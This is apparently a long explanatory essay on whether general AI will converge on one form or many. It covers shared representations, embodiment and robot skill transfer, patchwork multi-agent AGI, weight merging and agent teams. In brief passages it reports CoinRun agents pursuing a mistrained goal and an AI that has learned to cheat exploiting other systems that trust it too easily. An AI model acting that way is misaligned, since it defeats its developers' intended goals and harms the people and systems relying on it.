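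The resemblance between vision and language models is still the best evidence for a shared world. A network that has seen only pictures and one that has seen only text have no training examples in common, and copying each other's outputs can't explain their resemblance either. Huh and colleagues worked out how similar colours are from how often they occur together in small photographs, then compared the results with the representations of language models. Both arranged the colours roughly as people perceive them, which would be hard to explain if neither photographs nor text reflected anything real about colour.

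But this evidence doesn't rule out shared architecture as the cause of the resemblance. All 17 vision models and all 12 language models in the study by You and colleagues were transformers. The language models came from only three families, and one of these, OpenLLaMA, was an open reproduction of another. The 204 vision-language pairs therefore amount to far fewer than 204 independent tests. The 78 vision models that Huh and colleagues compared had more varied architectures, but they were all trained on images.

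In an early experiment described by Huh and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) joined the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a simple conversion layer, a technique known as model stitching. One network was trained on ImageNet, a collection of pictures of objects, and the other on Places-365, which contains pictures of scenes. The combined network still performed well, particularly when the join was in the early layers. So the two networks developed compatible representations from different photographs, though both were convolutional networks and both were trained on photographs that people had taken. Later work also stitched together networks with different objectives, and joined an English text encoder to a French decoder.

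Stitching requires care because a flexible enough conversion can make any two networks match. If a layer produces 512 numbers and we test only 500 pictures, there is almost always a linear conversion that turns its points into any other set of 500 points. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more generally that claims of convergence become nearly trivial on small samples if the permitted conversions are too flexible. A good test fits the conversion on some pictures and checks it on others.

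There is also direct evidence that architecture and data matter. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares four language models. By CKA, the three that process text from left to right resembled one another more than they resembled FLAN-T5, which processes it in both directions. The type of architecture predicted CKA similarity better than the developer or the source of the data did, although a second measure, neighbour overlap, showed no such division. Three of the four models reliably grouped words on related topics, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that looked different. This suggests that the models had learned which words people use together more than what the words mean. Because the study covers only four models, its results are a hint at most.

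The similar answers are also evidence for shared data. Time need not be compared to a river, so if models from several companies nearly all make that comparison, they probably learned it from the same human tradition or from one another. Shared mistakes are similar evidence when they are arbitrary. Shared data may therefore better explain the models' habits of expression, even if the world can explain why they put huskies near wolves.

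We could separate the explanations better by changing one thing at a time. We could train networks with the same architecture on simulated worlds with different physics. If their representations were as alike as those of networks trained on a single world, architecture would explain most of the resemblance. We could also train networks with different architectures and objectives on recordings of one world, selected by different people or by nobody. If those networks still became more alike as they improved, that would be strong evidence for the hypothesis of Huh and colleagues.

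### Abilities, methods and goals

Two networks can have similar representations without having the same abilities. Huh and colleagues stress that a language model that organises captions the way a vision model organises photographs still can't process raw pictures unless someone connects it to a network that can. An overlap of 0.16 also leaves room for the models to differ greatly on some items. A test on ordinary pictures may miss differences that appear only on unusual ones.

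Networks with similar representations may still have learned different things. A network that recognises cows and one that recognises grass will group the test pictures alike if cows and grass always appear together. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this as a philosophical objection to the Platonic hypothesis. Measures based on correlation can't show whether a pattern of activity represents one thing or another that always accompanies it, so we also have to look at how the network uses the pattern in its tasks.

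*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models of pictures and text are alike, but objects that Huh and colleagues never make clear what the models are converging on. The world is a collection of events, and a representation can be accurate about events without becoming more like them. Two maps of a city can also both be accurate without resembling each other, if one shows its drains and the other its bus routes.

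Models that represent the world in similar ways may still have different goals. One company could fine-tune a model to encourage users to take out loans, while another fine-tunes a copy of the same model to warn them about debt. Both copies could keep nearly the same representation of loans, interest and risk.

Huh and colleagues also limit their claim to systems that must do well at many tasks. A system that predicts protein shapes and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and for a narrow job a shortcut may be more efficient than an accurate picture of reality. They note that even among systems with broader aims, robotics has not yet shown the same convergence as vision and language. They attribute this partly to hardware, because robots are expensive and slow, which limits the amount and variety of data they can gather.

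## What bodies and environments contribute

Huh and colleagues attribute the lack of convergence in robotics partly to expensive, slow hardware. Another possible cause is that robots have different bodies. A robot with one long arm has to fold a shirt differently from a robot with two short arms, and both fold it somewhat differently from a person. If intelligence depends on the body, general AI could take a different form in each body.

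Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses and acts. People make three different claims about it:

1. A system can't have general intelligence without a body.
2. A body makes learning faster, but a system can manage without one.
3. The kind of body determines the kind of intelligence.

Only the third claim leads directly to many forms. The first could be true, and intelligence could need a body, without the body determining its form, just as an acorn needs soil but grows into an oak in either clay or sand. The second is about the speed of learning, and a slow learner can develop the same form of intelligence as a fast one.

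### The arguments for bodies

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case for bodies in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Most AI programs of the time reasoned about a simplified description of the world. Brooks objected that the programmers had already done the hard part by choosing what went into the description. If programmers tell a program that people can sit and stand on chairs, the program never has to recognise a chair or work out which of the chair's many features matter.

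Brooks built robots in layers instead. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another made it head for distant places. Each layer connected sensing to action, and the robot kept no central model of the room because it could always look again. Brooks also argued from evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals that move and sense well, but comparatively little time to get from there to language. He expected reasoning to be fairly simple to add once machines could cope with the physical world. He also came close to the third claim, since he thought each species of robot would perceive its own version of the world through its own sensors.

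*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, makes the first claim. Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. Their main evidence is that the only agents everyone agrees are generally intelligent, people and other animals, all have bodies. This is weak evidence, because those agents are also all alive and made of cells, and few people think that AI has to be. Fellous and colleagues also count simulated bodies, if the system senses and acts in a continuous loop with its surroundings and keeps an identity over time. So even if they are right, a general AI might need only a simulated body in a physics simulator.

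Bennett's objection is to judging software on its own at all. He writes the success of a system as

$$f_3\big(f_2(f_1)\big)$$

where $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ is the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and $f_3$ is the environment, which determines whether the behaviour succeeds. A change in $f_2$ or $f_3$ can turn success into failure while the software stays the same. Robot grippers show how easily this happens. Wang, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Drives Reuse*, describe two robot simulators, one of which takes repeated commands to open or close the gripper, while the other takes a number for how far open it should be. Suppose that 1 means "keep closing" in the first and "fully open" in the second. A program that sends a 1 will then hold the cup in one simulator and drop it in the other.

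Bennett calls the idea of a software mind "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought the mind acted on the body through the pineal gland. He argues that the dependence on a reference machine found in mathematics also applies to physical machines. He prefers to compare whole systems, and calls one more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some more. Many pairs of systems can't be ranked this way. If a drone can inspect a roof but can't load a van, and a warehouse robot can load the van but can't inspect the roof, neither is more adaptable.

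However, the formula doesn't show that different bodies need different software. A program could move the gripper a little and use the result to work out what a 1 means on that robot. If one program can do this for every robot, $f_1$ can stay the same while $f_2$ varies.

In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) makes the most direct argument for many forms of AGI. He defines general intelligence as an agent's ability to exploit its environment for its own benefit in almost any situation it meets there. What an agent can exploit depends on its "specific form", which includes its sensors, limbs and internal structure, down to the molecules in an animal's cells. For example, a sparrow can perch on a branch that would be an obstacle to a horse. Minai concludes that agents can be generally intelligent in an infinite number of ways, and that AGI agents with very different forms may not even share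 a world.

Minai does, however, list seven things that every AGI agent will need, including perception, memory, internal drives and a model of its world. These needs give AGI agents at least a shared outline, much as animals with very different bodies all have to find food and avoid injury. He also asks whether AI researchers could agree on a limited set of canonical models, like species or genera, to prevent an uncontrolled variety. AGI would then take several forms rather than one or an endless number, but only if people chose to limit them.

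### What systems without bodies can do

If the first claim is true, systems without bodies should fail at some part of general intelligence. They don't seem to fail at mathematics or programming. The leading models work on famous open problems, and Anthropic says that Claude now leads about a quarter of the work on its next models. GPT-6 Astra also did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

Brooks expected machines to master the physical world first and reasoning later. The opposite happened, and robot builders now rely on the reversed order. A typical robot model is a vision-language-action model, a network trained first on pictures and text, then on producing movements.

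People who think general intelligence requires a body can reply that language models depend on human bodily experience, since what the models read about hot stoves and heavy boxes came from people who had touched them. Minai calls this second-hand "book learning" and says that it often fails on simple tasks. He may be right, but then general intelligence requires only that someone had a body, not that the system itself has one. Fellous and colleagues suggest instead that language models may have a simulated form of general intelligence, and that embodiment may be the key to actual general intelligence. We can test this only if the simulated and actual forms would perform differently on some task, and the obvious candidates are physical tasks.

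Housework is still very difficult for robots. The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a competition in which a simulated two-armed robot on wheels does household jobs. According to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), the 2026 edition has 100 jobs, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, and supplies about 1,950 hours of human demonstrations. Robots get partial credit, so meeting three of a job's four goal conditions scores 0.75. Even so, *Foresight* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 edition scored only 26 percent overall. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) tested a newer system on five of the 2026 jobs, including making microwave popcorn, and it succeeded in 37 of 100 attempts. π0.5, a well-known robot model from Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 7.

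General models can help control robots. Wang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra control simulated robots by writing short programs, which drew on a shared library of skills such as picking things up. Astra built the library through practice, without any demonstrations or changes to its weights. On RoboCasa365, a set of kitchen tests, it succeeded in 37.5 percent of attempts at new scenes and tasks, compared with 10.6 percent for π0.5. On jobs with several steps, it succeeded in 43.75 percent of attempts at one group that was new to it, but in only 15 percent at another group that it had practised in other kitchens. In *RoboHarness* (2026), a general model beat the 2025 BEHAVIOR winner at picking up trash (0.87 to 0.67) but lost to it at turning on a radio (0.40 to 0.60). The general model had only five attempts at each job, using instructions that a person had written for that job.

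Astra failed in ways that someone who thinks bodies matter to intelligence would predict. It had trouble working out how movable parts would respond, and some of its later actions undid what it had already achieved. It was also unreliable at jobs that needed precise alignment and steady contact. People who have used taps and doors since childhood rarely have to think about any of this.

A shortage of data could also explain the failures. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai et al., 2026) cites the roboticist Ken Goldberg's point that language and vision models can learn from the whole internet, while no dataset of similar size records what a robot saw together with the commands it carried out. If this is the main problem, recordings of other robots might solve it without the model needing a body of its own while learning. Either way, the failures count against general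 intelligence only if its definition includes physical work. Several definitions of AGI leave it out, and by those the first claim already looks doubtful.

The second claim is more plausible. It is supported by *Embodied Intelligence* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey that presents embodiment as the most promising route to AGI. The survey describes the psychologist Linda Smith's view that infants learn how objects behave by handling them. Children also learn to speak from far less language than a model is trained on. But children have parents who answer them and brains shaped by evolution, so we can't attribute the whole difference to their bodies. A fair test would give two copies of one learner the same amount of experience and let only one of them act.

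### Moving skills between robots

Robots are the best test of the third claim, because researchers can give the same model different bodies. If the body determines the kind of intelligence, what a model learns with one body should be of little use in another.

Early evidence was encouraging for people who expect one form. In 2023 a large group of laboratories pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot in the Open X-Embodiment collection. Wang and colleagues report that the collection showed positive transfer, meaning that data from some robots made a model better at controlling others.

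Newer models can transfer a skill to a robot that has never performed it. *π0.7* (2026), by Ai, Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, describes a model with about 5 billion weights, trained on data from several kinds of robot, videos of people and material from the internet. The team collected most of its laundry data on small, light robots with two arms, and none on UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier. When the model was asked to fold shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, it succeeded 80 percent of the time.

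Ten experienced human operators tried the same job by remote control and succeeded 80.6 percent of the time. They too had folded shirts with the small robots, but never with the UR5e arms. On a measure that gives credit for partly folded shirts, the operators scored 90.9 percent and the model scored 85.6 percent.

The model adapted its movements to the UR5e arms. Operators of the small robots had often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it, but on the UR5e arms the model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits their shape and position better. In another test, putting a shirt in a bag, the small robot needed one arm to hold the bag open, while a single UR5e arm could reach over and drop the shirt in.

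The body did affect the behaviour, as Brooks and Minai would expect. But one set of weights produced both kinds of behaviour, which counts against the third claim. Arguments from animals depend on each mind having one body and developing with it for life. A robot model can control a small robot and a large one on the same day, so no single body determines what the model is like.

The results come from the company that makes the model. Ai and colleagues say that success is often above 90 percent for tasks the model has seen, and between 60 and 80 percent for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They also admit that with so much training data they can't be sure which tasks are really new. The model had already learned other jobs on the UR5e arms, so it had to combine a familiar skill with a familiar body, which is easier than using a body for the first time.

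Wang and colleagues tested Astra on unfamiliar bodies, although only in simulation. After Astra had practised with six robots, they froze its library of skills and moved it to four others. With one, a two-armed robot similar to one it had practised with, Astra succeeded in 74.0 percent of attempts, compared with 88.5 percent on the same tasks with the practice robots. The other three differed more, and Astra's success with them depended heavily on how much time it had. With a two-armed robot called Tiago, success rose from 32.5 to 75.0 percent when the limit was raised from 1,000 to 4,000 simulation steps.

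Other models also used the frozen library. With a limit of 2,000 steps on the three less familiar robots, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 67.3 percent of attempts, Astra in 66.7 percent, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in only 24.7 percent. All three models had the same bodies and skills, so the difference must have come from how well each model used them.

### Learning from human hands

A human hand differs from a robot's gripper much more than two robot arms differ from each other. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a robot could learn from people anyway. People wore cameras on their heads and wrists while doing household tasks, and software tracked their hand positions. The researchers trained the model π0.5 on these recordings as if the person were one more robot. Each recording contained something missing from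 the robot's own data for that task, such as a new home, new objects or a new rule.

| Job | What only the human data showed | Score without human data | Score with human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | A new kitchen | 32 percent | 71 percent |
| Tidying a dresser | A new home | 25 percent | 50 percent |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53 percent | 63 percent |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57 percent | 78 percent |

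The robot could already put eggs in cartons, but its training had not included anyone sorting them. It placed 57 percent of the eggs in the correct carton, little better than the half expected by chance with two cartons, so it had learned almost nothing about the sorting rule. Five hours of recordings of people sorting eggs were enough for it to learn the rule.

The human recordings helped only when the model had already trained on a wide variety of robot data. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models trained on different shares of the available combinations of scene and task. The recordings did not help models trained on none or a quarter of the combinations, but clearly helped those trained on three quarters or more. The gains grew again when the training included other kinds of robot.

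The internal representations changed in a similar way. Without robot training, the model's activity for human and robot recordings formed two separate groups, and the groups overlapped more as the training became more varied. This resembles the agreement between vision and language models, with bodies in place of senses. The evidence is weaker, because it comes from a plot that reduces thousands of dimensions to two, which can distort distances. Still, the overlap fits the test results, and we would expect the opposite if each body led to its own way of representing the world.

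Some skills also transfer through watching alone. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, a model that predicts what a robot's cameras will see next and how the robot should move. The researchers gave it 10 to 20 minutes of video of another robot or of people, without any record of the movements. Its average progress on nine new tasks rose from 38.3 percent to 55.4 percent with the robot video and 54.3 percent with the human video. The standard errors on the improved scores were about 10 points, so the true gains could be much smaller.

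### Where transfer stops

Almost all of these robots have the same kind of hand. Every robot arm in the π0.7 experiments has a gripper with two parallel jaws, as do both robots in the DreamZero test. Kareer and colleagues didn't try to infer from the recordings when a person's hand was open or closed, so the robot had to learn from robot data when to open and close its own. The experiments are therefore much better evidence about transfer between different arms than between different hands.

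*Cloak* (2026) similarly argues that most models for several robots remain tied to the bodies they trained on, because a new robot needs either new data or an extra component that has to learn its movements. One leading model transfers to new arms but always uses the gripper from its training. *Cloak* attributes much of this problem to appearance, since a model that has always seen one gripper in its camera image may fail when it sees a different one. It therefore hides the gripper from the model. If that is enough to make a skill transfer, the skill depended more on the gripper's appearance than on what it could do.

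The closer a skill is to physical movement, the less of it transfers between robots. Domae and colleagues arranged what robots can share in order, from the meaning of a task to information about joints. "Lift the cup" means the same for every robot, so a plan that includes it is easy to reuse. But how to hold the cup depends on the number of fingers, and how hard to squeeze depends on the fingers' material and on the motors. They placed 21 systems or groups of methods on a map of this kind, and all of them needed some further work before the shared part would run on a particular robot.

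Wang and colleagues built this division into their software. The shared skills contain no units or measurements for a particular robot. A separate adapter converts each command for each machine, and the researchers had to set up a new one for every new robot. In effect, only this small part of the system changed from one robot to another.

This suggests that the third claim is partly right. At least for robots with arms and grippers, the body strongly affects a system's movements but has little effect on its plans. A general AI might therefore need a different adapter for each kind of body but only one mind. We know much less about bodies that are very different from one another. None of these experiments tried to transfer a skill from a gripper to a tentacle, or to a machine that senses by echo. Minai's argument is strongest for agents like these, because they may have few tasks in common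 to transfer.

### What the training environment adds

A system's environment can shape it too, whatever its body. Two identical robots could pick up different habits if one learned in a single kitchen and the other in a hundred.

Ai and colleagues found that their earlier models often followed habits from training instead of instructions. In the training data, robots that cleared tables always put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a tub. When asked to do the opposite, the earlier models often failed. Training had done little to make them use the instruction, because the sight of a dirty table had always been enough to predict what to do. A later model, π0.7, did much better at the reversed task.

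Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, can produce the same problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs through obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers later put it somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the far right.

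They then varied the training environment by moving the coin in a small share of the levels, and the agents missed it less often in the test. A little arithmetic shows why this could work. Suppose the coin is worth 1 point and is away from the far right in a fraction $p$ of the training levels. An agent that always gets the coin earns 1 point per level. An agent that always runs right, and misses every coin that has moved, earns

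$$1 - p$$

If $p$ is zero, the two habits score the same, so training doesn't favour either one. If $p$ is 0.05, running right scores 0.05 points less per level, so training favours the agent that goes for the coin.

Recent robot research suggests the same, although its models learned by copying demonstrations and not from rewards. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of their robot data, and another without a random fifth. Both had the same amount of data, but the first did much worse on new tasks. Similarly, in the experiment by Kareer and colleagues, human recordings helped only after varied training.

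Varied training should make general systems more alike, because it removes habits that work in only one place. A system trained only in warehouses may keep its warehouse habits indefinitely, but it will also be less general. Different environments are therefore a better reason to expect lasting variety among specialists than among systems that can work almost anywhere.

This could change if systems keep learning after their release, which today's language models mostly don't do. Fellous and colleagues note that using a model leaves its weights unchanged, and that attempts to make models learn continually have damaged what the models had already learned. Minai expects AGI agents to learn throughout their lives, so their "factory settings" would not guarantee how they behave later. Two copies of one system could then come to behave differently if one worked in a hospital and the other on a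 building site.

Animals can't undo this kind of drift, because they can't merge what two brains have learned. AI developers can at least train one model on recordings from several. Physical Intelligence already trains π0.7 on recordings of its earlier, more specialised models performing tasks, including their failures, and π0.7 roughly matches those models on the tasks they specialise in.

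## One general system or a network of specialists

Physical Intelligence trained one general model on recordings of its specialised robot models. It could instead have kept the specialists and let them pass jobs to one another. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI may first arrive in much this way, as a "patchwork AGI". This is a network of agents that can together do what people do, although no single agent can. The alternative is a monolithic AGI, in which one model or agent has all the abilities.

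### How a patchwork would work

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the example of four agents preparing a financial report. Agent A takes the request and divides up the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and Agent D writes and runs code to look for trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. The network can analyse a company's finances, which none of the agents could do alone.

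The network's members may run on different models, or on the same model with different tools or software around it. Software written for one field often makes an agent better there and worse elsewhere, so two agents with the same weights can become specialists in different fields. Agents also need ways to find one another and exchange work. Companies have begun to release shared protocols for this, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. The network might become general slowly, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, when somebody adds a much better orchestrator, an agent that divides up the work as Agent A does.

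The economic argument is that the best model costs too much for most jobs. Suppose a leading model charges 50 cents for a job and gets it right 99 percent of the time, while a cheap one charges 1 cent and gets it right 90 percent of the time. If a mistake costs $c$ dollars, the expected cost of a job is

$$\text{leading: } 0.50 + 0.01c \qquad\qquad \text{cheap: } 0.01 + 0.10c$$

The cheap model is the better buy when a mistake costs less than about \$5.44. Customers with many small jobs will therefore want cheap models, plus a router that sends a job to the expensive model only when a mistake would cost more than that.

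But a cheap model doesn't have to be a specialist. OpenAI offered GPT-5 in two smaller sizes, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which were less capable but still general. Tomašev and colleagues expect that specialised models may still be slightly cheaper even if the leading models become much less expensive. They may be right, but a slightly lower price might not justify the trouble of choosing among hundreds of specialists.

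A developer can test a monolithic AGI before releasing it, but a patchwork AGI might arrive without anyone noticing, because nobody is responsible for the whole network. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, in enough areas to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents complete, and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. They could also map which agents work together and look for stable groups that exchange a lot of information, which Tomašev and colleagues call "intelligence cores". The network may also include people. If the agents set the goals and hire people only for narrow jobs, such as moving physical objects, Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

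Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a forerunner of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). His Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a growing collection of systems that perform tasks for people, whereas earlier writers on superintelligence had typically pictured something like a single mind pursuing its own goals. Agents are one kind of product in this collection, but Drexler does not consider them a "natural or necessary engine of progress" (quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*).

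He gave the reasoning step by step in his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019). AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks that AI can automate. As AI takes over more of this work, it gets better at producing new AI systems, including ones that speed up research further. Eventually it can supply a service for almost anything people want done, and he wrote that this comprehensive range of services takes the place of the generality in AGI.

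For Drexler, general intelligence is an ability to produce new skills, much as in the definitions of AGI based on learning. He also sees development as a collection of separate tasks, so no single system has to be capable of all of it. This would answer the objection that whatever develops a protein service one week and a laundry service the next must itself be a general AI.

### The case for one big model

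Sébastien Krier, a co-author of *Distributional AGI Safety*, has argued online that the idea of a "single genius model" overlooks practical limits, since running a model costs money and its context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once) is finite. He added that most innovations come from cooperation and competition, not from lone geniuses. Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, replied that Krier mistakes a human limitation for a fact about intelligence.

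People trade and sign contracts because they can't look into one another's minds, and they specialise because one brain can't hold everything and learning takes years. AI systems may not have these limits. Gietelink Oldenziel expects that a system that mastered contract law would send the relevant weights to the others, which would acquire the skill in milliseconds. Like the two halves of a brain, systems that can do this have little reason to stay separate and trade.

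He also points out that today's leading models are the best available at almost every task that AI does well, with a few exceptions such as Go, and that when one company finds an improvement, the others soon adopt it. He therefore thinks it makes more economic sense to spend on one huge model than on many specialised ones. For theoretical support he cites AIXI and the idea that one system can combine many others with almost no loss, if you ignore the computing power needed to run them all. His description fits language models well, though specialised models have lasted longer in fields such as protein structure.

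In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that a general model still needs the documents and instructions for a particular job, and that supplying them turns it into a specialist. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that any worker, human or machine, needs to know which job to do. For him, the question is whether one system can hold the experience for two jobs and switch between them, and he thinks it can. He expects the knowledge specific to one job to be small, since people become competent at most jobs within six months to three years and spend part of that time learning skills common to the whole profession. Another reader doubted that one model could ever hold the knowledge for every job, because new kinds of work may appear at least as fast as models gain the capacity to learn them, though neither this reader nor Gietelink Oldenziel had figures on this.

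Private information is a harder problem for him. Copies of the model that work elsewhere don't have access to a company's internal documents. A hospital's copy and an insurer's copy might be able to exchange everything they know instantly, but the patients would object. Other readers compared taking in another system's weights to taking in another programmer's code, because the receiver has to make the new material work with what is already there and check it for anything harmful. An AI that has learned to cheat could also exploit others that trust it too easily. Separate owners therefore have reasons to keep their systems apart, and those systems would still need something like contracts. The argument for merging is much stronger when one company owns every copy.

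### Merging two networks

The argument also relies on the claim that one AI can pass a skill to another by sending weights. Sending all the weights does transfer the skill, because the receiver becomes a copy of the sender, but the receiver loses whatever it knew before. Combining what two networks know is harder.

The simplest method is to average them, weight by weight. The earlier three-unit network, $y = 4\max(0,a) - 3\max(0,b) + 5\max(0,a-b)$, shows what can go wrong. Suppose one team has the units in the order P, Q, R and another has them in the order Q, P, R. Averaging the two networks' weights produces

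$$y = 0.5\max\left(0,\tfrac{a+b}{2}\right) + 0.5\max\left(0,\tfrac{a+b}{2}\right) + 5\max(0,a-b)$$

which gives 12 instead of 19 for $a=3$ and $b=1$. The first two units have each become a useless blend of P and Q. If we put both networks' units in the same order before averaging, the answer is 19 again.

Researchers measure this kind of damage with the loss barrier. They move in a straight line from one network's weights, $\Theta_A$, to the other's, $\Theta_B$, and find how far the loss $L$ rises above the average of its values at the two ends:

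$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le 1} L\big((1-\lambda)\Theta_A + \lambda\Theta_B\big) - \tfrac12\big(L(\Theta_A)+L(\Theta_B)\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of the second network in the blend, so $\lambda = 0.5$ is the plain average. If the barrier is about zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity, and any blend of them works about as well as the originals.

In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) tried to remove the barrier by reordering units. They could not try every order, because a ResNet-50, a common image network, has about $10^{55{,}109}$. Their fastest method reorders the units one layer at a time to bring the two sets of weights as close together as it can, and usually finishes within minutes. It worked about as well as matching units by their activity on real data.

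Ainsworth and colleagues used reordering to eliminate the barrier between two ResNets trained separately on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They also merged networks trained on different data, and the merged network had a lower test loss than either original, but not a higher accuracy. On ImageNet, reordering reduced the barrier but did not remove it. They suspect that wider networks would do better.

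This is evidence for convergence because training runs with different seeds can end in nearly the same place if we ignore the order of the units. But the two networks must have the same architecture. If one company's model has more layers than another's, or wider ones, their units can't be matched one to one. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no reordering could connect, so the effect depends on how ordinary training works as well as on the architecture.

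To merge more than two networks, the method in *Git Re-Basin* reorders each network to match the average of the rest. But *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that the average of unmatched networks may be a bad network, as it was with the three units. It proposes merging in pairs, so that eight networks become four, then two, then one.

Copies fine-tuned from one base model usually need no reordering. Their units start in the same order, and fine-tuning tends to move the weights only a little. A model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, and an output of $uv$ shows why small moves help. Both weights start at 1. Suppose two copies have to raise the output to $1+x$, and one does so by changing $u$ while the other changes $v$. The average of the two copies has the output

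$$\left(1+\tfrac{x}{2}\right)^2 = 1 + x + \tfrac{x^2}{4}$$

so it is off by $x^2/4$. If $x$ is 0.1, the error is only 0.0025. If $x$ is 3, each copy correctly gives 4, but their average gives 6.25.

When the copies have learned different things, averaging also weakens both skills, because the result contains only half of each change. Engineers can instead add both changes in full, but this works only if the change one copy underwent in learning law doesn't disturb what the other learned about medicine.

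### Copies that keep learning

Copies of a model that learn on the job will diverge unless they share every update. Suppose a weight is 5 in both copies, the step size is 0.1, and the gradient is 4 at a hospital and 2 on a building site. If each copy uses the average gradient, 3, both weights move to 4.7, and the copies remain one model that learns in two places. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists this kind of sharing among the advantages of digital minds, but only for collectives whose members are alike.

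Sharing every update means sending a lot of data. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would have to send 2 terabytes per update, which would take more than half an hour at a gigabyte per second. Compression would help, but copies scattered across hospitals and building sites would probably synchronise only now and then.

The copies would drift apart between those times. Averaging would work while they were still close together, but in the two-weight example, copies that moved ten times as far would have a hundred times the error. One reader who replied to Gietelink Oldenziel said that copies that learn by changing their weights may stop being compatible, and that the only way to pass on an important skill may be to clone the copy that has it. If a clone of the hospital's copy replaced the building site's, the site would gain the hospital copy's skills but lose those its own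 copy had learned.

Copies could also store their experience as text and exchange notes without changing their weights. The same reader warned that only the copy that wrote a note may fully understand it, because each copy may use words in its own way. Developers could instead collect records from all the copies and train a new version on them, as Physical Intelligence did. This takes more resources than averaging the weights, and training on new material can damage old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Gietelink Oldenziel presumes that a solution to continual learning will also solve this problem.

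If developers retrain often, copies will differ only for weeks or months at a time. The differences are more likely to last where owners refuse to pool their records, so how long they last depends at least as much on who controls the data as on the mathematics of merging copies.

### Single agents against teams

Even if a company can put every skill into one model, a team of agents might get more done with the same resources. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. All the agents had the same tools and instructions, and the single agent could take as many steps as a whole team.

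They tried four kinds of team. Independent agents worked alone, and a final step joined their answers without checking them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigned and reviewed the work. Members of a decentralised team debated with one another, and a hybrid team had both an orchestrator and some direct discussion. The table gives the percentage change from a single agent's score, so a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 percent appears as +81 percent.

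| Tasks | Single agent's score | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 percent | +57 to +81 percent |
| Web research | 32 percent | −35 to +9 percent |
| Office tasks | 63 percent | −11 to +6 percent |
| Command-line tasks | 34 percent | −19 to +2 percent |
| Fixing software | 52 percent | −15 to −2 percent |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 percent | −70 to −39 percent |

Financial analysis divides naturally among several agents, since one can follow regulatory news while a second reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Planning in the building game Minecraft has no such natural division. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. When a team did the same task, one agent researched the recipe and another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third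 agent's work was necessary.

Across all the tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3 percent worse on average than single agents, but this figure means little by itself because it depends on the choice of tasks. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. The table fits this rule only roughly. Decentralised teams improved slightly on office tasks, where single agents already scored 63 percent, and teams gained almost nothing on command-line tasks, where single agents scored 34 percent. If the rule holds, teams will become less useful for any given task as models improve, although they could still help with harder tasks that single agents mostly fail.

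Mistakes spread more easily when nobody checks the work. Kim and colleagues used logs of the agents' activity to estimate how much extra work poor coordination caused. By this measure, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. But when they counted failed tasks, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

A later study, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), looked at agents that have to deal with a user while they work, a case that earlier principles for teams had left out. It concludes that anyone who proposes a team for such work should have to show that it helps.

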